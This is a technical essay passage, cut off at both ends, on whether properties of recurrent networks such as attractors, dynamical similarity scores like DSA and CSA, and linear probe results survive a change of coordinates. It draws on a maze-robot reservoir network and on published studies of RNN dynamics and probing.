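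In the two-choice system, a state that enters one basin never visits the other attractor. The uncued network's state visits both halves of the plot on every circuit, so without noise it follows one cycle, and no change of coordinates can turn one cycle into two attractors. (The activity may not return to exactly the same state after a whole number of steps. In that case it moves round a closed curve, and the average number of steps per lap is the invariant.)

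There may be other attractors that the published runs never reached. A robot that starts in an unusual position or network state might circle one side forever. We would have to try many starting states to rule this out.

A change in sampling, unlike a change of coordinates, can turn one attractor into two. Suppose we record the network's state only when the robot enters the central corridor. The record alternates between p before a left turn and q before a right turn, which is a cycle of length 2. If we record only every second entry, we get p, p, p or q, q, q, depending on where we start. If the original cycle is attracting, small disturbances die out, so p and q are separate attractors in this second record, each with its own basin. The paper's phrase fits the second record. Anyone who counts attractors therefore has to say how often they recorded the state.

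The cued network is different because its rule depends on the cue. If the cue is always "left", we would expect a cycle of about 350 steps round the left side, and if it is always "right", a similar cycle round the right side. These cycles would belong to two different rules, which the experimenters choose between by setting the input, so they would not be two attractors of one system that runs without cues.

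### Continuous attractors and their fragility

A property that doesn't depend on the coordinates may still be extremely sensitive to the network's weights. Continuous attractors are the best-known example. According to Ságodi and colleagues, a continuous attractor is a manifold on which every state is a fixed point and towards which nearby states move. Neuroscientists use it to explain how a circuit could remember a continuous quantity, such as head direction. An input moves the state to a point on the manifold, where it stays after the input ends.

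Their simplest example has two neurons that inhibit each other. If we write w for the strength of the inhibition, the equations are

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁)

When w = 1, every state between (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a fixed point. The eigenvalues are 0 along this line and −2 across it, so the network returns quickly to the line after a disturbance but does not move along it. All of this is invariant, because any diffeomorphism turns the line into another curve of fixed points with the same eigenvalues.

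Changing w by 1%, from 1 to 1.01 or 0.99, leaves the network with two memories or one instead of infinitely many. For values of w other than 1, the eigenvalues at the middle of the line are w − 1 and −w − 1. If w is 1.01, they are 0.01 and −2.01. The middle point is then unstable and the only stable states are the two ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the network has become a two-choice system. If w is 0.99, the eigenvalues are −0.01 and −1.99, and every state on the line moves toward the middle point, which is the only stable state.

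No change of coordinates turns any of these three networks into another, because they have different numbers of fixed points. Over short times, though, they are hard to tell apart. After 10 units of time, a state's distance from the middle of the line has grown by about 10% in the first altered network and shrunk by about 10% in the second. After 500 units, the first has moved almost every state to an end of the line, and the second has reduced the distance by more than 99%.

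Invariance concerns one network described in different coordinates, while robustness concerns changes to the network itself. A property can have either without the other. The distance between two attractors changes only slightly when the weights change slightly, but it depends on the coordinates. The line of fixed points doesn't depend on the coordinates, but almost any change in the weights destroys it. The number of fixed points is invariant, and it is also robust to small changes in the weights if all the fixed points are hyperbolic, because exactly one fixed point then remains near each old one. This is no longer guaranteed when an eigenvalue is zero, and a continuous attractor has a zero eigenvalue at every point.

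Part of the continuous attractor does persist. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem of Fenichel, which applies if the manifold is connected, closed and bounded, and attracts strongly everywhere. After any sufficiently small change to a smooth system, the system still has a manifold diffeomorphic to the old one, and states that start on it stay on it, except perhaps at an edge. The states on it are no longer all fixed, but they drift slowly. A ring of fixed points therefore remains a ring, with b1 = 1, although the movement on it may change completely.

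In a six-neuron version of a published model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, the fixed points form a continuum in the shape of a hexagon. Adding random numbers with a variance of 1/100 to the weights reduced the continuum to between 2 and 12 fixed points. Over a range of perturbation sizes, the number of fixed points depended only on the direction of the perturbation.

Trained networks varied in a similar way. Ságodi and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 64, 128 and 256 units to keep track of an angle, ten for each combination of size and architecture. All the solutions they analysed had a slow manifold with the topology the task required, though they describe its topology in detail only for a representative set. The manifold was most often a ring on which stable and unstable fixed points alternated. The number of fixed points varied a great deal, and networks with different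 numbers could perform equally well over the 256 time steps used in training but very differently when they had to keep track of the angle for longer.

Ságodi and colleagues argue that these networks all approximate one continuous attractor, although someone who compared only their fixed points would conclude that the networks had found many unrelated solutions. They measure how good each approximation is by the greatest speed on the manifold. After a time t, the average distance between the state and its starting point is at most t times that speed.

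Speed and distance both depend on the coordinates. The bound holds in any coordinates, but the number used to rank the networks changes with them, so rescaling some neurons could change the ranking. Measuring the drift in degrees of the reported angle would avoid this, because it uses the network's output instead of its state. They also check that, along the ring, one eigenvalue is slow and the others are much faster. Away from fixed points, eigenvalues aren't strictly invariant, but the change is proportional to the local speed, so it is small on a slow manifold unless the new coordinates bend sharply.

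The maze network's cycle is probably robust as well as invariant. The robot keeps alternating despite the noise in its reservoir, which suggests the cycle attracts nearby states. If it attracts them at a definite rate, a small change in the weights will shift the cycle and perhaps alter its period by a few steps, but the robot will still follow a single cycle through both sides of the maze.

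## Testing from recorded activity whether two networks share the same dynamics

A maze reservoir with new random connections would differ from the first by far more than a small change in the weights. It might steer the robot just as well, but only a conjugacy between the two would show that they work in the same way. Researchers who study animals have only recordings, so they have to look for a conjugacy without knowing the update rule.

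### Thousands of networks trained on the same tasks

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. They used every combination of four network designs, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts. In the flip-flop task, three input lines carry occasional pulses of 1 or −1, and the network outputs the latest pulse on each line. In the second task, the network receives a number and produces a sine wave of the corresponding frequency. In the third, it keeps a running total of one of two noisy inputs, and a context signal selects which.

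The geometry of two networks' activities can be compared by finding the linear maps that make them correlate most strongly. In one such comparison, networks clustered by design and activation function. Stretching and rotation alone can't explain the clusters, because the method allows for both. The similarity score also had little to do with how well the networks performed. On average, trained and untrained networks with ReLU units were more similar to each other than either were to networks with tanh units.

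The fixed points agreed much better across networks. A typical flip-flop network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered pulses, with unstable points between them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it went. The resulting transition probabilities hardly depended on the network's design or activation function. In the sine-wave task, each input frequency gave one fixed point with a mildly unstable oscillation at about the required frequency. The running-total networks all had an approximate line of fixed points, but its arrangement was still more similar among networks with the same activation function.

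Some of this agreement comes from the procedure. The comparison needs equal numbers of fixed points, so it excluded the flip-flop networks that did not have the most common number, less than 10% of the total. It also counted very slow states as fixed points, and slowness depends on the coordinates.

The flip-flop task does not force a network to use fixed points either. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that a linear map could predict from the activity of earlier networks. On classic neuroscience tasks, the resulting networks held information in constantly changing activity, without fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds, and some did better under difficult new conditions. The agreement found in 2019 therefore seems to reflect the solutions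 that ordinary training tends to produce.

Ordinary training can produce different solutions to the same task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical training settings, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for one task. Huang, Singh and colleagues measured this variation, called solution degeneracy, in 3,400 networks on four tasks (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2024). Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike, even after accounting for differences in how the neurons were numbered. Larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights.

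Training that changed the internal weights more also made the networks' dynamics more similar. But it made their performance vary more on trials or delays twice as long as in training, so similar dynamics on the training task do not guarantee similar behaviour under other conditions. Training does not change the maze reservoir's internal weights at all, which puts it at the opposite extreme. If the trend extends that far, reservoirs with different random connections should have relatively varied dynamics.

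### A linear rule for measurements

Huang and colleagues compared dynamics with a method based on the Koopman operator. A measurement, in this context, is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as one neuron's activity or its square. If the network follows x(n+1) = F(x(n)), the Koopman operator K turns a measurement g into the measurement that gives the value of g one step later:

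(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even if F is not, because the next value of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their next values. For example, take a network with the nonlinear rule

x₁ → 0.9x₁

x₂ → 0.5x₂ + x₁²

In one time step, the three measurements x₁, x₂ and x₁² become 0.9x₁, 0.5x₂ + x₁² and 0.81x₁². Each new value is a weighted sum of the old three, so a 3 × 3 matrix describes the network exactly. Most nonlinear systems would need infinitely many measurements, so researchers use a finite list that gives an approximation.

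A conjugacy h relates the matrices of two systems in a particular way. Let Φ(x) be the list of measurements on the first system and Ψ(y) the list on the second, which follows y(n+1) = G(y(n)). Suppose that Φ(F(x)) = AΦ(x) and Ψ(G(y)) = BΨ(y), and that some matrix P translates between the lists, so that Ψ(h(x)) = PΦ(x). Then

BPΦ(x) = Ψ(G(h(x))) = Ψ(h(F(x))) = PAΦ(x)

and therefore BP = PA, provided no measurement in Φ is a combination of the others. If P is invertible, B = PAP⁻¹. We have replaced a search for an unknown curved map with a comparison of two matrices, but P must come from some relabelling h.

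### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, built Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Join each recorded state to several neighbouring ones in time to make one long list. This step, called delay embedding, can make up for unrecorded neurons under certain conditions, and it supplies nonlinear measurements, because later activity is a nonlinear function of the current state.
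2. Keep the r combinations of these numbers that vary most, and rescale them to equal variance.
3. Find the r × r matrix A that best predicts the next step.
4. Do the same for the second network to get B, and compute

d(A, B) = min ‖A − QBQ⁻¹‖

The minimum is over all orthogonal matrices Q (rotations and reflections), and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Another version of the score uses an angle between 0 and π.

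Ostrow and colleagues first trained 240 networks on the flip-flop task. A comparison of shapes separated the networks by design and activation function, while DSA gave distances between them close to zero. The researchers took the DSA result to be correct because the 2019 study had found equivalent fixed points in such networks, so that study's caveats also apply to this test.

A second test used three kinds of network whose dynamics were known: one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable fixed point. The researchers tuned the inputs so that all three produced the same average trajectories. Comparing the shapes of these averages could not distinguish the networks, but a linear classifier using the DSA distances distinguished them almost perfectly. This was possible because the noise in individual trials showed how each network responds to small disturbances.

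They also took a ring attractor and passed every neuron's activity through a sigmoid function of varying steepness. This bends the ring without changing its topology, and the angular distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. When they instead removed neurons to turn the ring into a line, the distance between the line and the ring came close to π/2. They conclude that DSA measures how far two systems are from being conjugate.

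### Two ways for the alignment to fail

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, dispute this conclusion. They show that an orthogonal alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

Two networks can have conjugate dynamics even when no rotation or reflection maps one onto the other. Suppose one network follows x₁ → 0.9x₁ + x₂ and x₂ → 0.5x₂, and another follows y₁ → 0.9y₁ and y₂ → 0.5y₂. The shear y₁ = x₁ + 2.5x₂, y₂ = x₂ turns the first rule into the second, so they are conjugate. But if A and B are their matrices, the smallest value of ‖A − QBQ⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections Q is 0.85, because none of them can undo the shear.

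The general condition depends on the weights given to the states, which determine which measurements are perpendicular. Godara and colleagues show that, with complete lists of perpendicular measurements, P is orthogonal only if h carries the first system's weights onto the second's. If every state in an interval has equal weight, even a change of units breaks this condition.

DSA partly avoids this problem because step 2 in effect weights states by how often the recording visits them. If two recordings visit corresponding states equally often, h maps one set of weights onto the other, and the shear in the example becomes a rotation after rescaling. But real recordings may not meet this condition, and even if they do, the finite lists of measurements may still not match.

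To show that an orthogonal alignment isn't sufficient, Godara and colleagues use Bernoulli shifts. The first system is a record of coin tosses that extends endlessly into the past and future, with an update rule that moves the record along by one toss. The second system does the same with rolls of a three-sided die. Each system also carries an extra bit that never changes, though the argument would work without it.

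The Koopman operators of the two systems match exactly. Apart from the constants, we can build every measurement from patterns that involve finitely many tosses. Each update shifts a pattern one place along the record, so each pattern generates an endless chain of shifted copies. Both systems have infinitely many such chains, and pairing them one by one gives the infinite-dimensional equivalent of an orthogonal alignment.

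The systems themselves are not conjugate, because a conjugacy would have to match their fixed points one to one, and their numbers of fixed points differ. A record that repeats after n steps is determined by a word of n symbols, so there are 2ⁿ such records for the coin and 3ⁿ for the die. The extra bit doubles these counts to 2·2ⁿ and 2·3ⁿ. At n = 1, the coin system has 4 fixed points and the die system has 6.

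The pairing of chains isn't a relabelling of states because it doesn't preserve multiplication. Relabelling the states turns the product of two measurements into the product of the relabelled measurements, which a general rotation of the list of measurements doesn't do. The counterexample concerns exact operators, and Godara and colleagues do not run DSA on recordings of the two shifts, so it remains open how often this failure occurs in practice.

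Ostrow and colleagues suggested searching over all invertible matrices if conjugacy is the only concern. That would reduce the distance in the shear example to zero, but it would allow even more alignments that don't correspond to any relabelling.

### Searching only over relabellings

Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA), the replacement that Godara and colleagues propose, starts from a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, where θ stands for one or more adjustable numbers. For each candidate, it finds the matrix P_θ that best satisfies Ψ(h_θ(x)) = P_θΦ(x) at a set of sample states. The score is

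d(A, B) = min ‖P_θA − BP_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖

with the minimum over θ. Every matrix in the search therefore comes from an actual relabelling.

They tested CSA on ten logistic maps, x → kx(1 − x), with k between 2 and 4. They computed the distance between every pair of maps, then changed the description of one map in each pair and checked whether the pattern of distances stayed the same. In one test, they described the maps with two different lists of measurements, one of sines and cosines and the other of polynomials. The correlation between the old and new distances was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA. In another test, they replaced each state x with x + θ sin(πx). DSA's correlation fell below 0.5 as θ approached 0.3, while CSA's stayed close to 1 and the search recovered roughly the right θ.

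The last test used delay embedding, as DSA normally does. Godara and colleagues compared the system x → 1/2 + r(x − 1/2), which shrinks towards 1/2, with smoothly relabelled copies. CSA gave distances of at most about 0.08. DSA's distances, divided by the square root of the matrix size, rose to between 0.5 and 0.8. The two scores have different scales, but DSA's clearly grew with the relabelling.

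The restriction to rotations does not fully explain this result. In the original coordinates, the distance from 1/2 shrinks by the factor r at every step, so the recording can reveal only two nonzero eigenvalues, 1 and r. In the relabelled coordinates, the recorded number is a curved function of the old one, and its higher-order parts shrink by higher powers of r. The two fitted matrices therefore have different eigenvalues, and no invertible matrix could align them. Godara and colleagues also left out the rescaling to equal variance, so they did not test DSA exactly as published.

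The same system is an easy test for CSA. All its delayed measurements are straight-line functions of x, so P_θ can have rank at most 2, and the score measures little more than one rate of decay. The 0.08 score is also an average over conjugate pairs, so a score that was low for every pair of systems would pass too. The logistic maps therefore provide better evidence that CSA can separate systems.

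All these systems are one-dimensional, and in every experiment the search family contained the true relabelling. In the delay-embedding test, CSA also used the known update rules to calculate measurements at new states, which nobody could do with a brain recording. Godara and colleagues present the experiments as a controlled demonstration and acknowledge that the score depends on the chosen family. With 1,400 neurons, it would be much harder to choose a family broad enough to contain the true relabelling and small enough to search.

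It is also unclear which kind of conjugacy CSA tests for, because the paper defines conjugacy with any bijection but uses smooth families in its experiments. The difference matters even for the logistic maps. The maps with k = 2.2 and k = 2.9 both settle at one fixed point while alternating around it. A continuous relabelling turns one map into the other, but no smooth relabelling can, because the eigenvalues at their fixed points differ (−0.2 and −0.9).

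If the objection to DSA holds for large trained networks, the trends Huang and colleagues found may partly be trends in geometry. They kept DSA's settings the same for each task, but that doesn't remove its dependence on coordinates.

### What each method ignores

The alternatives to DSA differ in which relabellings they ignore. FastDSA, introduced in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025), keeps DSA's orthogonal alignment but chooses the matrix size automatically and finds Q more efficiently. It ran about 15 times faster than DSA on the ring-attractor tests and gave similar answers. Because it keeps the orthogonal alignment, it has the same theoretical weakness. Behrad and colleagues consider it an advantage that fastDSA can separate two systems with identical eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. But angles between eigenvectors depend on the coordinates,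 so if the two systems are conjugate, fastDSA has detected a difference in how the dynamics are described, not in the dynamics themselves.

DFORM, which Chen, Vedovati and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a smooth invertible map between two systems and checks how well it carries the trajectories of one onto those of the other. It is designed to ignore all diffeomorphisms and, because it compares orbits, differences in speed along them. It comes closest to the definition of smooth equivalence, but a poor match may only mean that the search failed to find a suitable map.

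MARBLE, published by Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues in 2025, divides the flow of activity into small patches around the recorded states and summarises each patch with a neural network. Two recordings count as similar if they contain similar patches in similar proportions. In one of MARBLE's modes, rotating a patch doesn't change its summary. Bending the manifold without changing distances along it, like rolling up a sheet of paper, therefore doesn't affect the comparison in this mode, but stretching it can.

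| Method | What it compares | Relabellings it is designed to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, fastDSA | fitted matrices | rotations and reflections of the delay coordinates |
| CSA | fitted matrices | those in a chosen family |
| DFORM | trajectories | diffeomorphisms, with changes of pace |
| MARBLE (one mode) | small patches of flow | rotations of each patch |

### Comparing two maze networks

For the maze robot, the choice of recording may matter more than the choice of method. Suppose two uncued networks, each with its own robot, repeat their circuits exactly every 700 steps. Matching each step of one circuit to the same-numbered step of the other gives a conjugacy between the two recorded loops. But the same matching works for any system that repeats every 700 steps, including a robot that takes 700 steps to go round the left side alone. A noise-free recording of the cycle therefore reveals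 only the period of the dynamics.

To learn more, researchers would have to record how the activity returns to the cycle after a disturbance. The noise in the reservoir provides small disturbances, and starting the robot from many positions would provide larger ones.

Sensor input also complicates the comparison. *InputDSA* points out that DSA ignores inputs, so it may classify two similar systems as different if their inputs differ. DSA could therefore assign a large distance to two identical reservoirs in mazes of different shapes. We could treat each robot and its network as one system without outside input, but we would then be comparing the mazes as well as the networks.

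## Linear readouts, distances and the case for preferred axes

A curved relabelling changes DSA's scores because DSA depends on distances and angles. Researchers often decide what a network represents by using nearest-neighbour probes, cosine similarities and flat decision boundaries, which also depend on distances, angles or straight lines. A change of coordinates can reverse any of their results. One reply is that a network's neurons supply preferred coordinates, which researchers should not change.

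### Neighbours, right angles and flat boundaries

Suppose one neuron's activity x is 0, 1 and 3 in three recorded states. The state with x = 1 is nearer to the state with x = 0 than to the state with x = 3. Researchers sometimes take logarithms of activity, adding a small constant to avoid the logarithm of zero. With y = ln(x + 0.1), the three values become −2.30, 0.10 and 1.13, and the middle state is now nearer to the state with x = 3. If the robot turned left after the state with x = 0 and right after the state with x = 3, a nearest-neighbour probe would predict a left turn for the middle state from x and a right turn from y. The prediction from y also depends on the constant. It is a right turn for any positive constant below 1 and a left turn for any constant above 1, with a tie at exactly 1.

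More data can remove this disagreement. If the probe had also stored a state at 1.01, that state would be nearest in both coordinates, because a continuous relabelling keeps very close states close.

A linear change of coordinates can also change angles. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart, but the linear map y₁ = x₁ − x₂, y₂ = x₂ sends them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. A network can keep two variables from interfering with each other without storing them along perpendicular directions, although researchers sometimes cite perpendicular directions as evidence that it does so. If a network stores the variables a and b in the state a(1, 0) + b(1, 1), the readout weights (1, −1) recover a and the weights (0, 1) recover b, with no interference. This works because a step v that changes one variable doesn't change the readout of the other, whose weights w satisfy wᵀv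 = 0. Under an invertible linear map A, v becomes Av and wᵀ becomes wᵀA⁻¹, so wᵀv is the same in all linear coordinates.

For flat boundaries, suppose that the activities x and y of two neurons trace a ring of radius 1 before left turns and a ring of radius 2 before right turns, while a third neuron, with activity z, stays silent. No plane has one ring on each side. Any half of the space that contains the outer ring also contains the whole disc inside it, and so the inner ring too. Now apply the shear

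(x, y, z) → (x, y, z + x² + y²)

whose inverse subtracts x² + y². It lifts the inner ring to height 1 and the outer ring to height 4, so the plane at height 2.5 separates them.

The same trick works for any two closed and bounded sets of states that don't touch, as long as one axis, z, is free. We choose a smooth function that equals 0 on one set and 1 on the other, and add it to z. So if we allow every smooth relabelling, "left and right are linearly separable" means little more than "left and right do not overlap".

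### Information and its readers

Mutual information measures how much a state reveals about something else, such as the next turn, without using distances or straight lines. If X is the state and Y is the turn,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the turn and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the state. When left and right are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit. In the ring example, the state settles which turn follows, so the mutual information is 1 bit too.

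No invertible map h can change this number. By the data processing inequality, processing a state cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. We can calculate h(X) from X and X from h(X), so both have the same mutual information with the turn.

But mutual information is a weak test of representation. If the maze network never repeats a state during a circuit, its state has 1 bit of mutual information with the next turn, but also with any other label that splits the moments of the circuit into equal halves, even one chosen at random.

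A linear probe asks for more, because it has to find the answer with a weighted sum. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure that takes such limits into account. They describe a reader by a set V of functions, each of which turns a state into probabilities for the possible labels. The reader may also ignore the state. The usable information is

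I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any function in V can achieve, where the penalty is −log₂ of the probability the function gives to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without access to the state. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information equals R² times the variance of Y, up to a constant factor.

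In the rings example, suppose the reader is a logistic classifier, which turns a weighted sum of x, y and z into a probability. Before the shear, symmetry means the classifier can do no better than assign a probability of 1/2 to each turn, so the usable information is 0. After the shear, the classifier can use the height to get as close to certainty as we like, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

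Xu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with encrypted messages. Decrypting a message makes the sender's plans far easier for any realistic reader to predict, but does not increase the message's mutual information with those plans. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data processing inequality, since the transformation only makes existing information more usable.

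A change of coordinates leaves usable information unchanged if we also change the reader, so that every function in V first converts the new coordinates back into the old ones. Linear decodability therefore depends on both the state and the reader. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "an observer-relative generalization of Shannon information".

### Control tasks for probes

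A probe with enough capacity can learn labels that have nothing to do with how a network organises its states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector. They trained probes to predict from these vectors which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn the control task only by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

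A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real tags but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and hardly affected accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

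Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify the word itself, from which a probe can often guess the part of speech.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a high control score always reflects the probe's own capacity. Its method probes a language model by giving it the task as a prompt. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper explains that randomly chosen labels may still depend on something in the network's states. Hewitt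 and Liang's random tags depend on word identity, which is useful for a language model to encode.

Control tasks remain a standard baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This goes too far if "encodes" means that the network uses the property, because a simple probe may find a pattern that has no effect on the network's output.

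*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the controls to states that occur in sequence. Its probes predict which states from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them in. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position in the chain. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which tests how well the probe recovers position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers discussed in the main text did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. On average, their AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) was higher by 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

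### The maze probes again

Chaix-Eichel and colleagues report no control task for the probes they trained on the maze network. Their comparison with the sensor readings partly serves as one, because it shows that the same two classifiers cannot predict the next turn from just any record of the robot's journey. Position is also less of a problem than in a chain of reasoning, since the robot passes every point in the corridor equally often before left and right turns.

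A more worrying possibility is that the probes recognised individual passes. If the corridor takes up 100 of the roughly 350 steps between turns, the 900 recorded states come from only nine passes. Because the reservoir's units are slow, consecutive states are nearly identical. The researchers report separating the points into training and test sets, but not how. If they split them at random, almost every test state had a near-copy from the same pass in the training set, and a nearest-neighbour probe could score perfectly even if each pass had a random label. Holding out whole passes would prevent this. The regular predictions over 2,000 steps along the circuit suggest that the probes learned more than the identity of each pass, but a control with one random label per pass would directly test whether they did.

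The two successful classifiers also support different conclusions. With enough data from both strands of the trajectory, a nearest-neighbour probe will succeed whenever the strands do not touch, a topological property that no smooth change of coordinates can alter. If a classifier with a flat boundary succeeds, the strands also lie on opposite sides of a plane, which depends on the coordinates. Chaix-Eichel and colleagues do not specify whether their support vector machine used a flat or curved boundary.

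The probes' failure on the sensor readings shows only that the readings contained little information those two classifiers could use. The two passes through the corridor may still differ by tiny amounts that a better classifier could detect. The delay before the predicted turn flips may also reflect a limit of the probes, because without noise the joint state of the robot and its network determines the next turn at every moment.

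Later versions of usable information could make these comparisons more precise. *Data Checklist* describes a conditional version, which measures what an input adds when the reader already has another attribute. For the maze, it could measure what the reservoir adds to the sensor readings. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes a pointwise version that gives each instance its own score, which is negative if the reader would have done better without the input. Averaging these scores over many circuits would show where along the route the reservoir helps a given reader.

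The error bounds that Xu and colleagues prove for their estimates would not help much here. For linear readers, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples but grows with the size of the states. With 900 states, each with 1,400 activities between −1 and 1, and the turns coded as −1 and 1, the bound at 90% confidence can exceed 200, although the quantity being estimated cannot exceed 0.5.

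### Networks that store tokens by magnitude

Some networks store information in a form that ordinary probes cannot decode, although the networks themselves can use it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to take in a random sequence of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat it. The gates in these networks determine how much of each unit's activity carries over from one step to the next. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, repeated 95% and 97% of test sequences without a mistake, and the larger ones repeated practically all of them.

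If a network kept each position in its own set of directions, it would need to distinguish 30 × 9 = 270 combinations of symbol and position. The smallest networks instead used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and marked its position by magnitude. Similarly, the single number 3.52 can store the digits 3, 5 and 2. Rounding down gives the first digit, and subtracting that digit and multiplying by ten puts the next one before the decimal point. No weighted sum gives the second digit, because 3.9 and 4.0 are close together but have different second digits, while 3.5 and 4.5 are far apart but have the same one.

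The networks read their memory in a similar way. The symbol with the largest magnitude dominates the state, so the output layer can identify it. The network then receives this symbol as its next input and removes it from the state, which makes the next symbol dominant. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation.

They tested the idea by editing stored symbols. For a linear edit, they looked for a set of directions for each position and replaced the state's component in those directions with the one from another sequence. They also tried this with directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols. For a magnitude edit, they subtracted the old symbol's direction and added the new one's, both scaled according to position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

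| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one symbol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs of symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In a control with 64 units, restricting the scaling reduced the accuracy of the magnitude edit from 87% to 21%. The magnitude edit also works in large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success alone does not show that a network uses only magnitudes. The evidence that the small networks do so is that the magnitude edit succeeds and the other two edits fail.

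Linear probes and probes with hidden layers could not decode the whole sequence from the final state of the 64-unit networks, but probes that removed one symbol at a time could. The state clearly contains the sequence, since the networks go on to repeat it. The experiments show only that the other decoders Csordás and colleagues trained failed, which does not establish their conclusion that other decoders cannot read such a state.

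Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode every concept as a direction. The counterexample depends on using the network's own activities as coordinates. They also construct a nearly invertible map that gives each symbol in the sequence its own block of coordinates, and the representation is linear in those coordinates. So the hypothesis has content only if we first restrict which coordinates are allowed, for example to neuron activities and their linear combinations.

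The result also makes it harder to choose a decoder based on the network's own readout. The output layer of these networks begins with a weighted sum, as the maze robot's does, but it identifies only one symbol at a time. The recurrent connections are needed to recover the others, so the relevant decoder is the whole network running over several steps. It is unclear how common such representations are. They suit tasks that require recalling items in order, and in these experiments only the smallest networks relied on them.

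### The case for the neurons' own axes

One objection to this relabelling is that a network consists of neurons, and a mixture of neurons is usually not a neuron. Whether the network's behaviour supports this objection depends on whether its units are linear.

For a linear network it does not. Suppose that

x(n+1) = Ax(n) + Bu(n)

y(n) = Cx(n)

where u is the input and y the output. For any invertible matrix T, a second network with the weights (TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹) behaves identically. If its state starts at Tx, it stays equal to T times the state of the first network, and the factor T⁻¹ in the readout undoes the difference. Realisation theory, which studies the internal systems that can produce a given input-output behaviour, also proves a converse. If two linear networks start at zero and always respond identically, some T connects them, provided that inputs can drive each network to any state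 and outputs can reveal every difference between states. Control theorists call these conditions controllability and observability. No test of a linear network's behaviour can therefore single out the axes of its neurons.

With tanh units, relabelling usually takes us outside the class of tanh networks. If x(n+1) = tanh(Ax(n) + Bu(n)) and we set y = Tx, then

y(n+1) = T tanh(AT⁻¹y(n) + Bu(n))

Changing coordinates by an invertible matrix T turns a tanh network with weights A and B into a tanh network with weights TAT⁻¹ and TB only if T tanh(v) = tanh(Tv) for every v the network can produce. A 45° rotation does not meet this condition. If two units each receive a total input of 3, they each output 0.995, and the rotation combines these outputs into a value of 1.41, which no tanh unit can reach because its output is always below 1.

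In general, suppose one new unit mixes two old ones with nonzero weights t₁ and t₂. We would need

tanh(t₁v₁ + t₂v₂) = t₁ tanh v₁ + t₂ tanh v₂

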